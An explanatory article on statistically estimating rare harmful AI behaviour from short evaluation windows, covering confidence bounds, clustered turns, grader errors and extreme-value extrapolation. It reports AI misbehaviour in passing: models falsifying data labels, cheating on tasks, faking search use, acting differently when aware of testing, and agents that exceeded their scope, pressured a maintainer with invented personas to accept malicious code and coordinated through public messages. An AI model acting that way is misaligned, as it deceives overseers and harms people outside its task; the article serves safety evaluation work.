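# Estimating rare harmful AI behaviour from short evaluation windows when conditions change

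## The estimate and the assumptions behind it

A pre-deployment evaluation is a set of tests that a developer, or an outside organisation with the developer's permission, runs on an AI model before the public can use it. A language model produces text and, increasingly, operates software, so testers send it requests or set it tasks and record the results. Some tests check for harmful behaviour, such as giving working instructions for a dangerous chemical, falsely reporting that a job is finished, or deleting files without being asked. Such events are rare in a model fit for release. Their rate still matters because millions of people may use the model for months, but testers have to estimate it from days or weeks of testing.

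The *rate*, or prevalence, of a behaviour is the share of interactions in which it occurs. Developers often give it per 100,000 assistant turns, where a turn is one reply by the model. *Exposure* is the amount of use that an event count covers, in interactions, turns or hours. The *evaluation window* is the period and sample in which testers observe a model before making a forecast. Units have to match. If a conversation has ten turns, a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 turns occurs in roughly one conversation in 10,000, so confusing turns with conversations produces an error of a factor of ten.

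Estimating how often a model misbehaves is more useful than asking whether it can, mostly because the answer to the second question is so often yes. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) found that even jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals) that seem to fail can occasionally produce harmful output if one samples enough replies. A developer deciding on a release needs to know whether that means one event a year or a thousand a day, and whether the new model does it more than the old one. The developer can also check a stated rate against real traffic later, a use that OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) stresses. For the gravest harms, a single event may be too many, so the question is whether the expected number over the whole deployment is far below one.

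Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, argue that outside evaluators' results can give governments and the public grounds for confidence in a model's safety. They also warn of false negatives, where tests miss dangerous capabilities that a model has.

### Why testers see so little

Part of the trouble is that deployed models handle far more queries than evaluations include. Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI developer Anthropic, put the usual evaluation set at hundreds to thousands of queries, compared with billions a day for deployed language models. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary of the same work, gives the example of a jailbreak that fails thousands of times in testing but succeeds after a million real-world attempts. Developers can run larger tests,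 but even by replaying past conversations through a new model, OpenAI did not expect to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

Outside evaluators also have little time. Charnock and colleagues report that they get days rather than weeks, though access ranges from none before release to more than 20 business days. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with a safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). According to that report, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, had three days with the model. On two of those days, it had fast access to a version whose reasoning it could read. In one simulated task, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and in none of 20,000 control runs whose prompts explained the harm that wrong labels would do. Apollo did not consider low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence for or against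 the model's alignment, because the window was short and the model's reasoning often showed awareness of a test.

Thirty thousand runs is a sizeable sample, but three days leave little time to design the tests, find out what is wrong with them and run them again. Charnock and colleagues say longer windows allow for this, but that windows stay short because long ones take up the developer's staff and can interfere with a release date. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation of public statements made with an AI model's help and only spot-checked, reports that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most of the serious risks it covers. Most of the windows in the compilation are shorter, down to three working days for the UK AI Security Institute with Anthropic's Claude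 Opus 4.6.

Outside assessors may soon get longer access. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that four outside organisations would assess its internal models, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that Apollo would work inside the company for four months. OpenAI can withhold some information and chooses which staff Apollo may speak to. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale complained that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack. These limits probably matter for estimating rates, since an assessor would most likely learn from staff that a new tool or a change to the safeguards is due after release.

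### Ten thousand tests, ten million interactions

Suppose that testers run 10,000 interactions with a new model and find no harmful event, and that after release users have 10 million interactions with it. The forecast is one multiplication:

$$\text{expected events} = \text{rate} \times \text{exposure}$$

The exposure is 10 million. Zero events in 10,000 gives an observed rate of zero, and so a forecast of zero, which few people would believe. Here is what several true rates would mean before and after the release:

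| True rate per 100,000 interactions | Expected events in 10,000 tests | Expected events in 10 million deployed interactions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 1 |

"Expected" means the average over many deployments of this kind, so the count in any one deployment will vary around it. At a true rate of 1 per 100,000, a window of this size contains no harmful events about nine times in ten, and users then encounter about 100 in deployment. Even at 10 per 100,000, it contains none more than a third of the time. A window with no events is evidence against high rates, and statisticians can use it to put a confidence bound on the rate, but the plausible number of events in deployment still ranges from zero to a few thousand. For comparison, a behaviour right at OpenAI's floor of 1 in 200,000 would occur about 50 times.

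### What has to stay the same

The multiplication takes its rate from the window and its exposure from the deployment. That is legitimate if the process that produces the data has the same probabilities in both, an assumption that statisticians call *stationarity*. For a language model the assumption covers the mix of inputs, the model's behaviour on a given input, the system around the model (its tools, prompts and safeguards), and the *grader*, which is the model or classifier that labels whether a response shows the behaviour. Inputs and behaviour combine in a simple sum:

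$$r = \sum_x D(x)\,p(x)$$

Here $r$ is the rate, $D(x)$ is the share of interactions that consist of input $x$, and $p(x)$ is the *elicitation probability*, the chance that one sampled response to $x$ shows the behaviour. The surrounding system can change $p(x)$, and the grader determines how much of $r$ is recorded. A *distribution shift* is a difference in inputs or behaviour between testing and deployment.

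Users do not send the same prompts as testers. Multiplying Apollo's rate of 17 in 10,000 by 10 million gives 17,000 runs with falsified labels, but that figure would be meaningful only if users gave the model that same task 10 million times. Developers often deliberately weight their own test sets towards hard cases, and OpenAI warns that error rates on its difficult prompts do not represent average traffic. Jones and colleagues explicitly assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, so that they can study scale on its own. They add that data from a beta test would bring the two closer but would not account for changes over time. Such changes are ordinary, and OpenAI lists product changes, new tools, world events and seasons as examples.

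The model may also behave differently on the same input. Outside testers often get a version that is not quite final. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, as Astra seems to have done quite often. Apollo found that Astra voiced awareness of evaluation in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning effort. It is unclear whether this awareness raises or lowers the measured rate of harmful behaviour. A model might behave well because it knows it is being tested, so the test would understate the danger. But in simulated security exercises run by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment. The institute raised the possibility that the model might attack only when it has correctly worked out that the targets are simulated, in which case the test would overstate the danger.

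Changes to the surrounding system can have large effects that differ between models. For some computer and browser tasks, OpenAI measured how often its models caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised payment, with and without a written policy on when to stop and ask the user. The policy cut the rate from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. A correction factor based on GPT-5.6 Sol would have been badly wrong for Astra.

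A grader that misses half of all harmful replies halves every measured rate. One that wrongly flags one in every 10,000 harmless replies would report about 1,000 events in a deployment of 10 million that had none. Labelling choices can also change an estimate greatly. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests advanced models, tried to measure the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time, but the model cheated on a number of tasks. The estimate was about 11.3 hours with cheating counted as failure, 71 hours with those attempts excluded, and more than 270 hours with cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these figures robust. Counts of harmful events depend on labelling in the same way, although METR was measuring ability rather than harm. Graders also change between releases, which is one of OpenAI's reasons for telling readers not to compare scores directly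 across its older system cards.

### Too few tests, missing tails and changed conditions

The estimate in the running example can be wrong simply because there is too little data. Suppose every query has the same one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply. Ten thousand tests will almost certainly produce no harmful replies. Ten million would produce about ten, which is enough for a decent estimate.

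Now suppose that the model misbehaves every time on one query in a million and never on the others. The rate is the same, and the expected number of events in deployment is still ten. But the risk now sits in the *tail* of the distribution of elicitation probabilities across queries, meaning its extreme end, where few or no observations lie. Suppose the testers sample each of their 10,000 queries a thousand times, for ten million responses in all. If the risk were spread evenly, they would see about ten harmful responses. With the risk in the tail, there is a 99% chance that they would see none, because none of their 10,000 queries would be dangerous. In that case, more samples from the same queries would not help, and the testers would need other queries or some basis for extrapolating from the worst ones they have.

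More tests make the estimate more precise, but they don't correct for a change in conditions. Suppose that 1% of the interactions in the window are agentic tasks, in which the model operates tools over many steps, that 1 in 10,000 of these ends in harm, and that ordinary chat never does. The overall rate is then 1 in a million, so 10 million interactions should produce about ten harmful events. The original 10,000 tests include only 100 agentic tasks, so they would probably find no harm. With 10 million tests of the same mix, the testers would find about ten events and forecast about ten in deployment. A billion tests would make that forecast very precise. But if the developer then adds a tool that users like, and agentic tasks grow to 20% of use, the 10 million deployed interactions will produce about 200 harmful events.

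The extra tests provided enough data, but the forecast was still wrong by a factor of 20. They would have helped if the testers had kept the agentic results separate and known the new share of agentic tasks in advance. Even that is not enough if the new tool also changes how often an agentic task ends in harm. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) similarly acknowledge in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the paper behind OpenAI's replayed conversations, that old conversations may not reveal risks that come from a model's new abilities, however cleverly one samples them. Testing over more days helps slightly more than running more tests in the same period, because the testers can see some of the changes happen.

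### Calibration and accuracy

Testers often cannot observe the rate they care about, so they measure something easier, such as failures on difficult prompts. *Calibration* is a mapping from this indirect measure to an estimate of that rate. Fitting it requires an *overlap period*, when both the measure and the rate are available. Williams and colleagues used calibration as a baseline for their own method. They had both the scores on difficult prompts and the rates in real use for earlier models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, so they fitted a straight line between the logarithms of the two and used it to predict the rate for a later model, GPT-5.4.

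The same paper uses "rate calibration" differently, to mean how close the predicted rates came to the observed ones. *Forecast accuracy* is a less confusing name for that, and it can be high or low whether or not anybody fitted a mapping. One measure of it is the *multiplicative error*, the larger of forecast/observed and observed/forecast. An error of 2 means the forecast was too high or too low by a factor of two.

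Suppose, as an invented example, that every earlier model misbehaved in ordinary use at exactly one hundredth of its failure rate on difficult prompts. A new model fails on 1% of those prompts, so the mapping predicts 10 failures per 100,000 ordinary interactions. The actual rate turns out to be 30 per 100,000. The forecast is too low by a factor of 3, even though the calibration fitted its overlap period perfectly. Over 10 million interactions, that means 3,000 harmful events when the developer expected 1,000.

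## What counts of rare events show when the rate is constant

Suppose for now that nothing changes after release. Every interaction has the same probability $r$ of ending in harm, interactions don't influence each other, and the grader makes no mistakes. Even under these favourable conditions, a count of rare events supports weaker conclusions than one might expect.

### No events in the window

If the rate is $r$, the probability that $n$ interactions all pass without a harmful event is $(1-r)^n$. High rates make a clean window unlikely. Testers can therefore look for the rate at which a clean window would have had only a 5% chance, and treat anything higher as excluded:

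$$(1-r)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because $\ln(1-r)$ is close to $-r$ when $r$ is small, and $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$. For the 10,000 clean tests in the running example, the exact bound is 2.995 in 10,000 and the approximation is 3 in 10,000. These clean tests therefore can't rule out up to about 3,000 harmful events over 10 million interactions.

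The 95% describes the method. If the true rate were above the bound, fewer than 5% of such windows would be clean. This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate lies below the bound, which would also depend on how plausible the various rates were before testing. Raising the confidence to 99% only raises the bound to $4.6/n$, but showing that the rate is lower takes many more tests. To push the expected number of events below one over a deployment of 10 million interactions, at 95% confidence, testers would need 30 million clean tests, three times the size of the deployment.

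### A few events in the window

When the count $K$ is above zero, testers need a lower limit as well. The exact binomial interval, which statisticians also call the Clopper–Pearson interval, takes as its lower limit the rate at which $K$ or more events would have had a 2.5% chance, and as its upper limit the rate at which $K$ or fewer would have had a 2.5% chance. It is the right tool for stating which rates are compatible with a small count, because it doesn't rely on the bell-curve approximation that fails when $K$ is close to zero. Here is what it gives for 10,000 tests:

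| Events in 10,000 tests | Exact 95% interval, per 100,000 | Expected events in 10 million interactions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 37 | 0 to 3,700 |
| 1 | 0.25 to 56 | 25 to 5,600 |
| 3 | 6 to 88 | 600 to 8,800 |
| 10 | 48 to 184 | 4,800 to 18,400 |

The upper limit for zero events is 37 rather than 30 because a two-sided 95% interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error on that side. With a single event, the interval runs from 25 to 5,600, so the upper limit is more than 200 times the lower. With ten events, it is about four times the lower.

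In Apollo Research's data-labelling task, 17 of 10,000 runs with GPT-6 Astra involved falsification, which gives a confidence interval of about 10 to 27 in 10,000. None of the 20,000 control runs did, which gives a one-sided upper bound of 1.5 in 10,000. These ranges are far apart, so if the runs were independent, luck is a poor explanation for the effect of the added warning.

Some calculations need a single number, and zero is a bad one. Dividing a forecast by an observed rate of zero gives an infinite error, and the logarithm of zero does not exist. Williams and colleagues dealt with this by Jeffreys smoothing, which replaces the observed share $K/n$ with

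$$\frac{K+\tfrac12}{n+1}$$

as if the testers had seen half an extra event and half an extra non-event. In Bayesian terms, it is the average rate one should believe in after the test, given a standard prior (a starting distribution of belief) that favours no particular rate very strongly. They needed it for extremist content, for instance, where three earlier models had no failures at all on the difficult prompts. They also scored forecasts by how probable each forecast had made the observed count, and under that rule a forecast of exactly zero earns an infinite penalty as soon as one event occurs.

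For zero events in 10,000 tests, Jeffreys smoothing gives an estimated rate of 5 per 100,000, or 500 events in deployment. The older Laplace rule, $(K+1)/(n+2)$, gives twice as many. With no events observed, both estimates depend almost entirely on the sample size and the choice of rule, so neither should be treated as a finding. At ten events, the two rules differ by only 5%.

### The rarest new misbehaviour that an audit would catch

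The testers so far knew what they were counting, but Williams and colleagues also wanted to make a claim about misbehaviours that nobody had thought of. Before looking at the outcomes, they published (preregistered) the hypothesis that no new type of misaligned behaviour would occur in GPT-5.4's ChatGPT traffic above a certain detectable rate. The sample was about 700,000 items of real use from the second and third weeks after release.

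They assumed that their audit would catch any new type that appeared at least ten times in the sample, and that there were at most ten new types. They allowed a 5% chance of missing anything. The chance that at least one of ten types slips through is at most the sum of the ten separate chances, so each type gets a tenth of the allowance, 0.5%. The threshold $\theta$ is then the smallest rate that satisfies

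$$P\left[\text{Binomial}(700{,}000,\ \theta) \le 9\right] \le 0.005$$

Because the sample is so large and the rate so small, the count follows a Poisson distribution almost exactly, with mean $700{,}000 \times \theta$. A Poisson count with a mean of 20 falls below ten about 0.5% of the time. A mean of 20 corresponds to $\theta = 20/700{,}000$, or 2.86 per 100,000. The audit found no new type in GPT-5.4's traffic, which is consistent with the hypothesis. A type with a rate just below this $\theta$ would still produce about 280 events in 10 million interactions.

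Raising the limit of ten types to a hundred would raise the threshold only to about 3.4 per 100,000. The assumption of perfect recall, that the audit never misses a type with ten occurrences, matters much more. If the audit needed 50 occurrences to detect a pattern, the threshold would be 10 per 100,000. If it detected a random half of the occurrences, the threshold would be 5.7 per 100,000. The evidence for good recall is thin, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge. In retrospect, their audit would have caught "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, but that is only one behaviour, and a fairly common one. A deception that looks like ordinary helpfulness in each conversation could plausibly appear hundreds of times without the audit detecting it.

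For a known behaviour, testers can measure the grader's mistakes and correct for them. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, give a standard correction in describing how the image-sharing platform Pinterest estimates what share of views goes to forbidden content:

$$r = \frac{r_{\text{measured}} - f}{s - f}$$

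Here $s$ is the share of harmful cases that the grader catches and $f$ is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. If a grader flags 20 of every 100,000 replies, catches 80% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 10 of every 100,000 harmless ones, the corrected rate is 12.5 harmful replies per 100,000.

$f$ is hard to estimate because it is also a rare-event rate. Suppose the testers check the grader on 10,000 harmless replies and it flags none. By the bound for zero events, $f$ could still be 30 per 100,000, so false alarms could account for all 20 flagged replies. Reading the flagged replies by hand takes less work and would settle this, but it would not find the harmful replies that the grader missed. In routine use, Dobi and colleagues prefer to leave their estimate uncorrected and watch $s$ and $f$ for changes.

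### Turns from the same conversation

Everything above treats interactions as independent, and turns in a conversation usually are not. A user who has talked a model into one harmful reply will often ask for another. Suppose each conversation has $m$ turns, each turn either shows the behaviour (1) or does not (0) with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two turns in the same conversation have correlation $\rho$. The number of events in a conversation then has variance

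$$m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2 = m\sigma^2\left[1+(m-1)\rho\right]$$

If the turns were independent, the variance would be $m\sigma^2$, so the bracket is the factor by which clustering inflates it. Dividing the number of turns by this factor gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent turns that would be equally informative. With 20 turns per conversation and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is $1 + 19 \times 0.1 = 2.9$. For a rare behaviour, a correlation of 0.1 means that if one turn goes wrong, any other turn in the conversation has roughly a 10% chance of going wrong too.

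If the running example's 10,000 interactions are turns from 500 such conversations, they are equivalent to about 3,450 independent interactions. The upper bound on the rate after zero events then rises from 30 to about 87 per 100,000, which raises the bound on events in deployment from 3,000 to about 8,700. A window with no events gives no information about $\rho$, because there are no events to correlate. Testers have to use an estimate from an earlier model or guess.

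They can avoid the guess by counting conversations. Zero out of 500 means at most 0.6% of conversations contain a harmful event. Ten million turns make 500,000 conversations, so up to 3,000 of them could be affected, with one to 20 events in each. Williams and colleagues' graders labelled only the last assistant turn, which should remove most of the clustering within conversations, although several conversations may still come from the same user.

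Unequal weights also reduce a sample's effective size. Pinterest samples more of the content that looks risky, then corrects for this with weights. Dobi and colleagues estimate the effective size by squaring the sum of the weights and dividing by the sum of their squares. If half of 10,000 items have weight 1 and half have weight 3, the effective size is 8,000 equally weighted items.

### Nineteen actions in ten runs

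A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how much a count can depend on whether the unit is a run or an action. In July 2026 the institute set AI agents a hacking challenge on two simulated networks, using seven models over 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, spread across ten of those runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several fake people to press the maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused.

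Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%, with an exact 95% interval of 4.0% to 14.6%. AISI attributes two of the actions to a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the other 17 to Anthropic's Mythos 5, which leaves nine runs for Mythos 5:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% to 8% |
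| All | 122 | 10 | 4.0% to 14.6% |

The separate rows are more useful than the pooled figure, even though their intervals are wide, because nobody would deploy the models in the proportions used to pool them.

AISI states that the 19 actions were not separate incidents and came mainly from one sustained line of activity by one agent. Creating a fake identity, using it to vouch for the code and then editing the record are steps in a single plan, and an agent that takes one is very likely to take the next. Dividing 19 by 122 gives 0.16 actions per run, but the interval of 0.09 to 0.24 around that figure is wrong because it treats the actions as independent.

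The runs were not fully independent either. One agent left public messages on the code-hosting site GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Some runs also shared a misconfigured prompt. The intervals in the table are therefore too narrow, but the published counts are not enough to calculate by how much. AISI also terminated all runs within an hour of its security alert, so some may have ended before the agent had a chance to misbehave.

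Even a perfect interval would apply only to these test conditions. AISI had left the internet open and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. In a number of runs, the faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it had to go beyond the intended scope to solve the challenge, although some agents misbehaved even with the correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents to avoid deceiving people. AISI says that it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, and it is unsure when the agent understood that its targets were real. A single run was enough to establish that the behaviour happens, but neither 8.2% nor Apollo's 17 in 10,000 is a forecast for ordinary use.

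### How much testing a very low rate requires

Engineers faced the same problem with aircraft and reactor software long before there were language models to test. Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers a system required to have at most a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. At that rate, the expected wait for the first failure is 1.1 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies, and a single failure is still too few for a decent estimate. These figures assume a constant failure rate. Butler and Finelli note that if the rate varied during a flight, testers would have to estimate it separately for each point in time.

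This problem is smaller for language models, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once and a short reply takes seconds. Butler and Finelli also considered systems that can be tested quickly. If a system receives only one input a month in service and a test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough on average to see one failure at the required rate. But they add that someone also has to decide whether each output was correct, which often takes longer than producing it. For 30 million replies from a language model, this labelling would probably be a large part of the work. For agents that work for hours on a task, the runs are slow too.

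American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. Setting $3/n$ equal to the human rate gives the same distance. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover it.

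Measuring the death rate takes far more driving than bounding it. Estimating a rate to within a fraction $\delta$ at 95% confidence requires about $(1.96/\delta)^2$ events, however rare they are. For $\delta = 20\%$ that is 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles, which the same fleet would take 400 years to drive. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show an acceptable injury rate. The same formula applies to AI evaluations, where estimating a true rate of 10 per 100,000 interactions to within 20% takes about 960,000 interactions.

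Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, put the matter in terms of what will happen next. If a program has run for a time $t_0$ without failing, and one starts with no opinion about its failure rate, the probability that it runs for a further time $t$ without failing is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After 1,000 clean hours, the chance that the next 1,000 will also be clean is one half. Similarly, after 10,000 clean test interactions, the chance that the next 10,000 will be clean is one half, and the chance that all 10 million interactions in deployment will be clean is about one in a thousand.

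Fixing faults as they appear does not solve this. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Developers find and remove the frequent faults early, so the ones that remain are rare and removing one improves the program only slightly. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so the failure-free running time from before the repair no longer counts in full. A developer who retrains a model after a bad test result has the same problem.

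Multiplying failure rates gives the rate of joint failure only if the failures are independent. Suppose three versions of a program vote on each output, each fails once in 100,000 hours, and the system fails only if two fail together. If they fail independently, that happens about three times in 10 billion hours. Butler and Finelli point out that joint failures might instead occur once in 10 million hours, and a century of testing would most likely not reveal one. When other researchers ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Multiplying the miss rate of a model's refusals by the miss rate of a separate filter could underestimate joint misses for the same reason, since a prompt strange enough to defeat one may well defeat the other.

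### What evidence from before the test would have to show

The obvious reply is that nobody starts from ignorance. A developer has built similar models before, knows how it trained this one and has watched its predecessors in use. Littlewood and Strigini accept this and work out what it would take. They describe prior belief by two numbers, $a$ and $b$, which act like $a$ earlier failures in an earlier running time $b$. After $t_0$ without failure, the probability of a further clean period $t$ becomes

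$$\left(\frac{b+t_0}{b+t_0+t}\right)^{a}$$

If $a = 1$, $b$ has to be 9.99 million for an even chance of 10 million clean interactions after 10,000 clean tests. The developer's belief before the test must be worth nearly 10 million clean interactions, and the test supplies only a thousandth of the total. Littlewood and Strigini similarly conclude that if a program needs a median time to failure of a million hours and gets a thousand hours of testing, one essentially has to believe in the million hours beforehand.

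A long deployment of the previous model without failures could in principle provide that much evidence, but only if the new model resembles the old one in whatever determines the failure. Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure similarity between software products, and rates can change between neighbouring versions. In Williams and colleagues' data, hateful content rose from 17.8 per 100,000 turns with GPT-5.2 to 39.0 with GPT-5.4. For a behaviour that common, a prior that is wrong by a factor of two is still far better than none, and ordinary testing can correct it.

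For an event that has never happened, testing can't correct the prior in the same way. Suppose the old model had 100 million clean interactions, which puts an upper bound of 3 in 100 million on its rate. Testers would need 10 million clean tests to show directly that the new model's rate is no more than ten times that bound.

A developer's good record is even weaker evidence. If all $k$ earlier products met their targets, and one had no prior opinion about the developer, the probability that the next one does is $(k+1)/(k+2)$. After five successes that is 86%, so the next product still has a one in seven chance of missing its target. The record is stronger evidence when the changes between versions are small, provided that one understands how the parts interact. Littlewood and Strigini expect only a modest gain from combining several kinds of evidence.

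They think it more promising to design systems so that safety doesn't depend on an extremely low failure rate. Under British guidance for nuclear plants at the time, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so any further reduction in risk had to come from separate protection. Supporting a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands at 95% confidence takes about 30,000 tests without a failure.

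## Extrapolating from the worst tested queries to larger deployments

A count of harmful replies records every harmless reply as a zero, however close the model came to a harmful one. If one query produces a harmful reply once in 1,000 attempts and another once in a billion, a single attempt at each will almost always produce two harmless replies. Testers who can measure these probabilities can see how risky their worst queries are and how quickly the highest risk rises as they test more queries. They can then extend that trend to a number of queries they could never test.

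The curves used for this extrapolation come from *extreme-value theory*, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values of a sample. Engineers use it to choose the height of a dyke when their flood records are much shorter than the interval between the floods they worry about.

### The shape of the tail

The usual approach is to pick a high threshold $u$ and study only the values above it, called exceedances. For a wide range of distributions, the amount $y$ by which a value exceeds a high enough threshold approximately follows a *generalized Pareto distribution*:

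$$P(X > u + y \mid X > u) = \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

The scale $\sigma$ sets the units, and the shape parameter $\xi$ determines how quickly the tail thins out. At $\xi = 0$ the formula becomes $e^{-y/\sigma}$, an exponential tail, in which each step of $\sigma$ removes the same fraction of the remaining values. A positive $\xi$ gives a heavier tail, with extremes much further out. If $\xi$ is negative, no value can exceed $u + \sigma/|\xi|$.

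Solving for $y$ gives the level that belongs to an event $N$ times rarer than crossing the threshold:

$$y_N = \frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left(N^{\xi} - 1\right), \qquad \text{or } \sigma \ln N \text{ when } \xi = 0$$

Here is how far above the threshold that level lies, in units of $\sigma$:

| Event rarer than the threshold by | $\xi = -0.2$ | $\xi = 0$ | $\xi = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
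| 100 times | 3.0 | 4.6 | 7.6 |
| 1,000 times | 3.7 | 6.9 | 14.9 |

The shapes are hard to tell apart close to the threshold, where testers have data, but they differ by a factor of four a thousand times further out.

Estimating $\xi$ precisely takes many exceedances. The standard error of the maximum-likelihood estimate is about $(1+\xi)/\sqrt{k}$ for $k$ exceedances, so fifty of them give a standard error of about 0.14 when $\xi$ is near zero. An estimate of zero is therefore compatible with true values from about −0.28 to 0.28. Even if $\sigma$ were known exactly, the level exceeded 1,000 times less often than the threshold could be anywhere from 3.1 to 21 scale units above it. If the fifty exceedances are the top 0.5% of 10,000 tested queries, that level is exceeded by one query in 200,000, which is still far more common than one in 10 million. Lowering the threshold would provide more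 exceedances, but they would include more ordinary values, for which the generalized Pareto formula may not hold.

### From the ten worst queries to one in a million

Jones and colleagues built their forecasting method on this theory. In their summary of the work, they compare the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and using the pattern to predict how cold it is further down.

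They start by finding the elicitation probability $p$ of every query in a test set. One can do this by sampling many replies per query, but in most of their experiments they computed the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which needs only a single pass through the model. They then turn each probability into a score:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.0001 has a score of −2.22, 0.001 has a score of −1.93 and 0.5 has a score of 0.37. Any score converts back to a probability between 0 and 1, so extending a line of scores never produces an impossible probability.

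Next comes the share of queries above each score, $S(\psi)$. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, a later study of the method, infer from a plot in the original paper that the $i$-th highest of $m$ scores gets a share of $i/(m+1)$. Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to the ten highest scores by ordinary least squares:

$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

The slope $a$ is negative, because fewer queries exceed a higher score. To find the score $Q_\psi(n)$ that only one query in $n$ exceeds, set the share to $1/n$ and solve:

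$$-\log n = a\,Q_\psi(n) + b \quad\Rightarrow\quad Q_\psi(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

The equation in the original paper has a sign error, with $\log n - b$ in place of $\log n + b$. Schwarzer and Niekum give the correct version. Inverting the transformation converts the score back into a probability, $Q_p(n) = e^{-e^{-Q_\psi(n)}}$.

Suppose that in a test set of 1,000 queries, the riskiest 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least 0.0001 and the riskiest 0.1% of at least 0.001. To keep the arithmetic short, this example draws the line through these two points instead of fitting it to ten. Every tenfold increase in $n$ then multiplies $-\ln p$ by the same factor, which is 0.75 here because $-\ln p$ falls from 9.21 to 6.91. Three more tenfold increases bring $-\ln p$ to 2.91 at one query in a million, a probability of about 0.054. The equation as printed would give 0.99, so the error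 is presumably only in the printed equation and not in the calculations.

If the value at 0.1% were 0.0005 instead of 0.001, the forecast would drop to about 0.014. In a set of 1,000 queries, the top 0.1% is a single query, so chance variation in that query can change the forecast by a factor of four. Fitting ten scores reduces this effect, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts remain sensitive to which queries are in the test set.

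Fitting a straight line also means assuming that $\xi = 0$ for the scores. Extreme-value theory allows three families of limiting distribution, and Jones and colleagues chose the one with $\xi = 0$, the Gumbel, so they call their approach the Gumbel-tail method. They justify this choice by analogy with training. Trying more queries and keeping the worst is a little like optimising for longer, and when developers train a language model for longer, the logarithm of its loss tends to fall linearly with the logarithm of the computation used. The analogy makes the assumption plausible but does not derive it.

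The choice strongly affects the forecast. If we kept the scale from the example and changed only the shape above the top 0.1%, the forecast for one query in a million would be 0.013 with $\xi = -0.2$ and 0.34 with $\xi = 0.2$. The fit uses only ten scores, which leave a standard error of roughly 0.3 on $\xi$, too large to tell which value is right. Jones and colleagues leave testing the fit of the other families and adding uncertainty estimates to future work.

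### Three forecasts from one line

The same line can answer different questions, and Jones and colleagues distinguish three:

- *Worst-query risk* is the largest elicitation probability among $n$ deployed queries. The forecast is simply $Q_p(n)$.
- *Behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold $\tau$. To forecast it, one finds the $n'$ at which $Q_p(n') = \tau$ and takes $1/n'$.
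- *Aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one harmful reply when the model answers each of $n$ queries once, or $1 - \prod_i (1-p_i)$. They forecast it by simulation, drawing ordinary queries from the tested values and those rarer than one in $m$ from the line.

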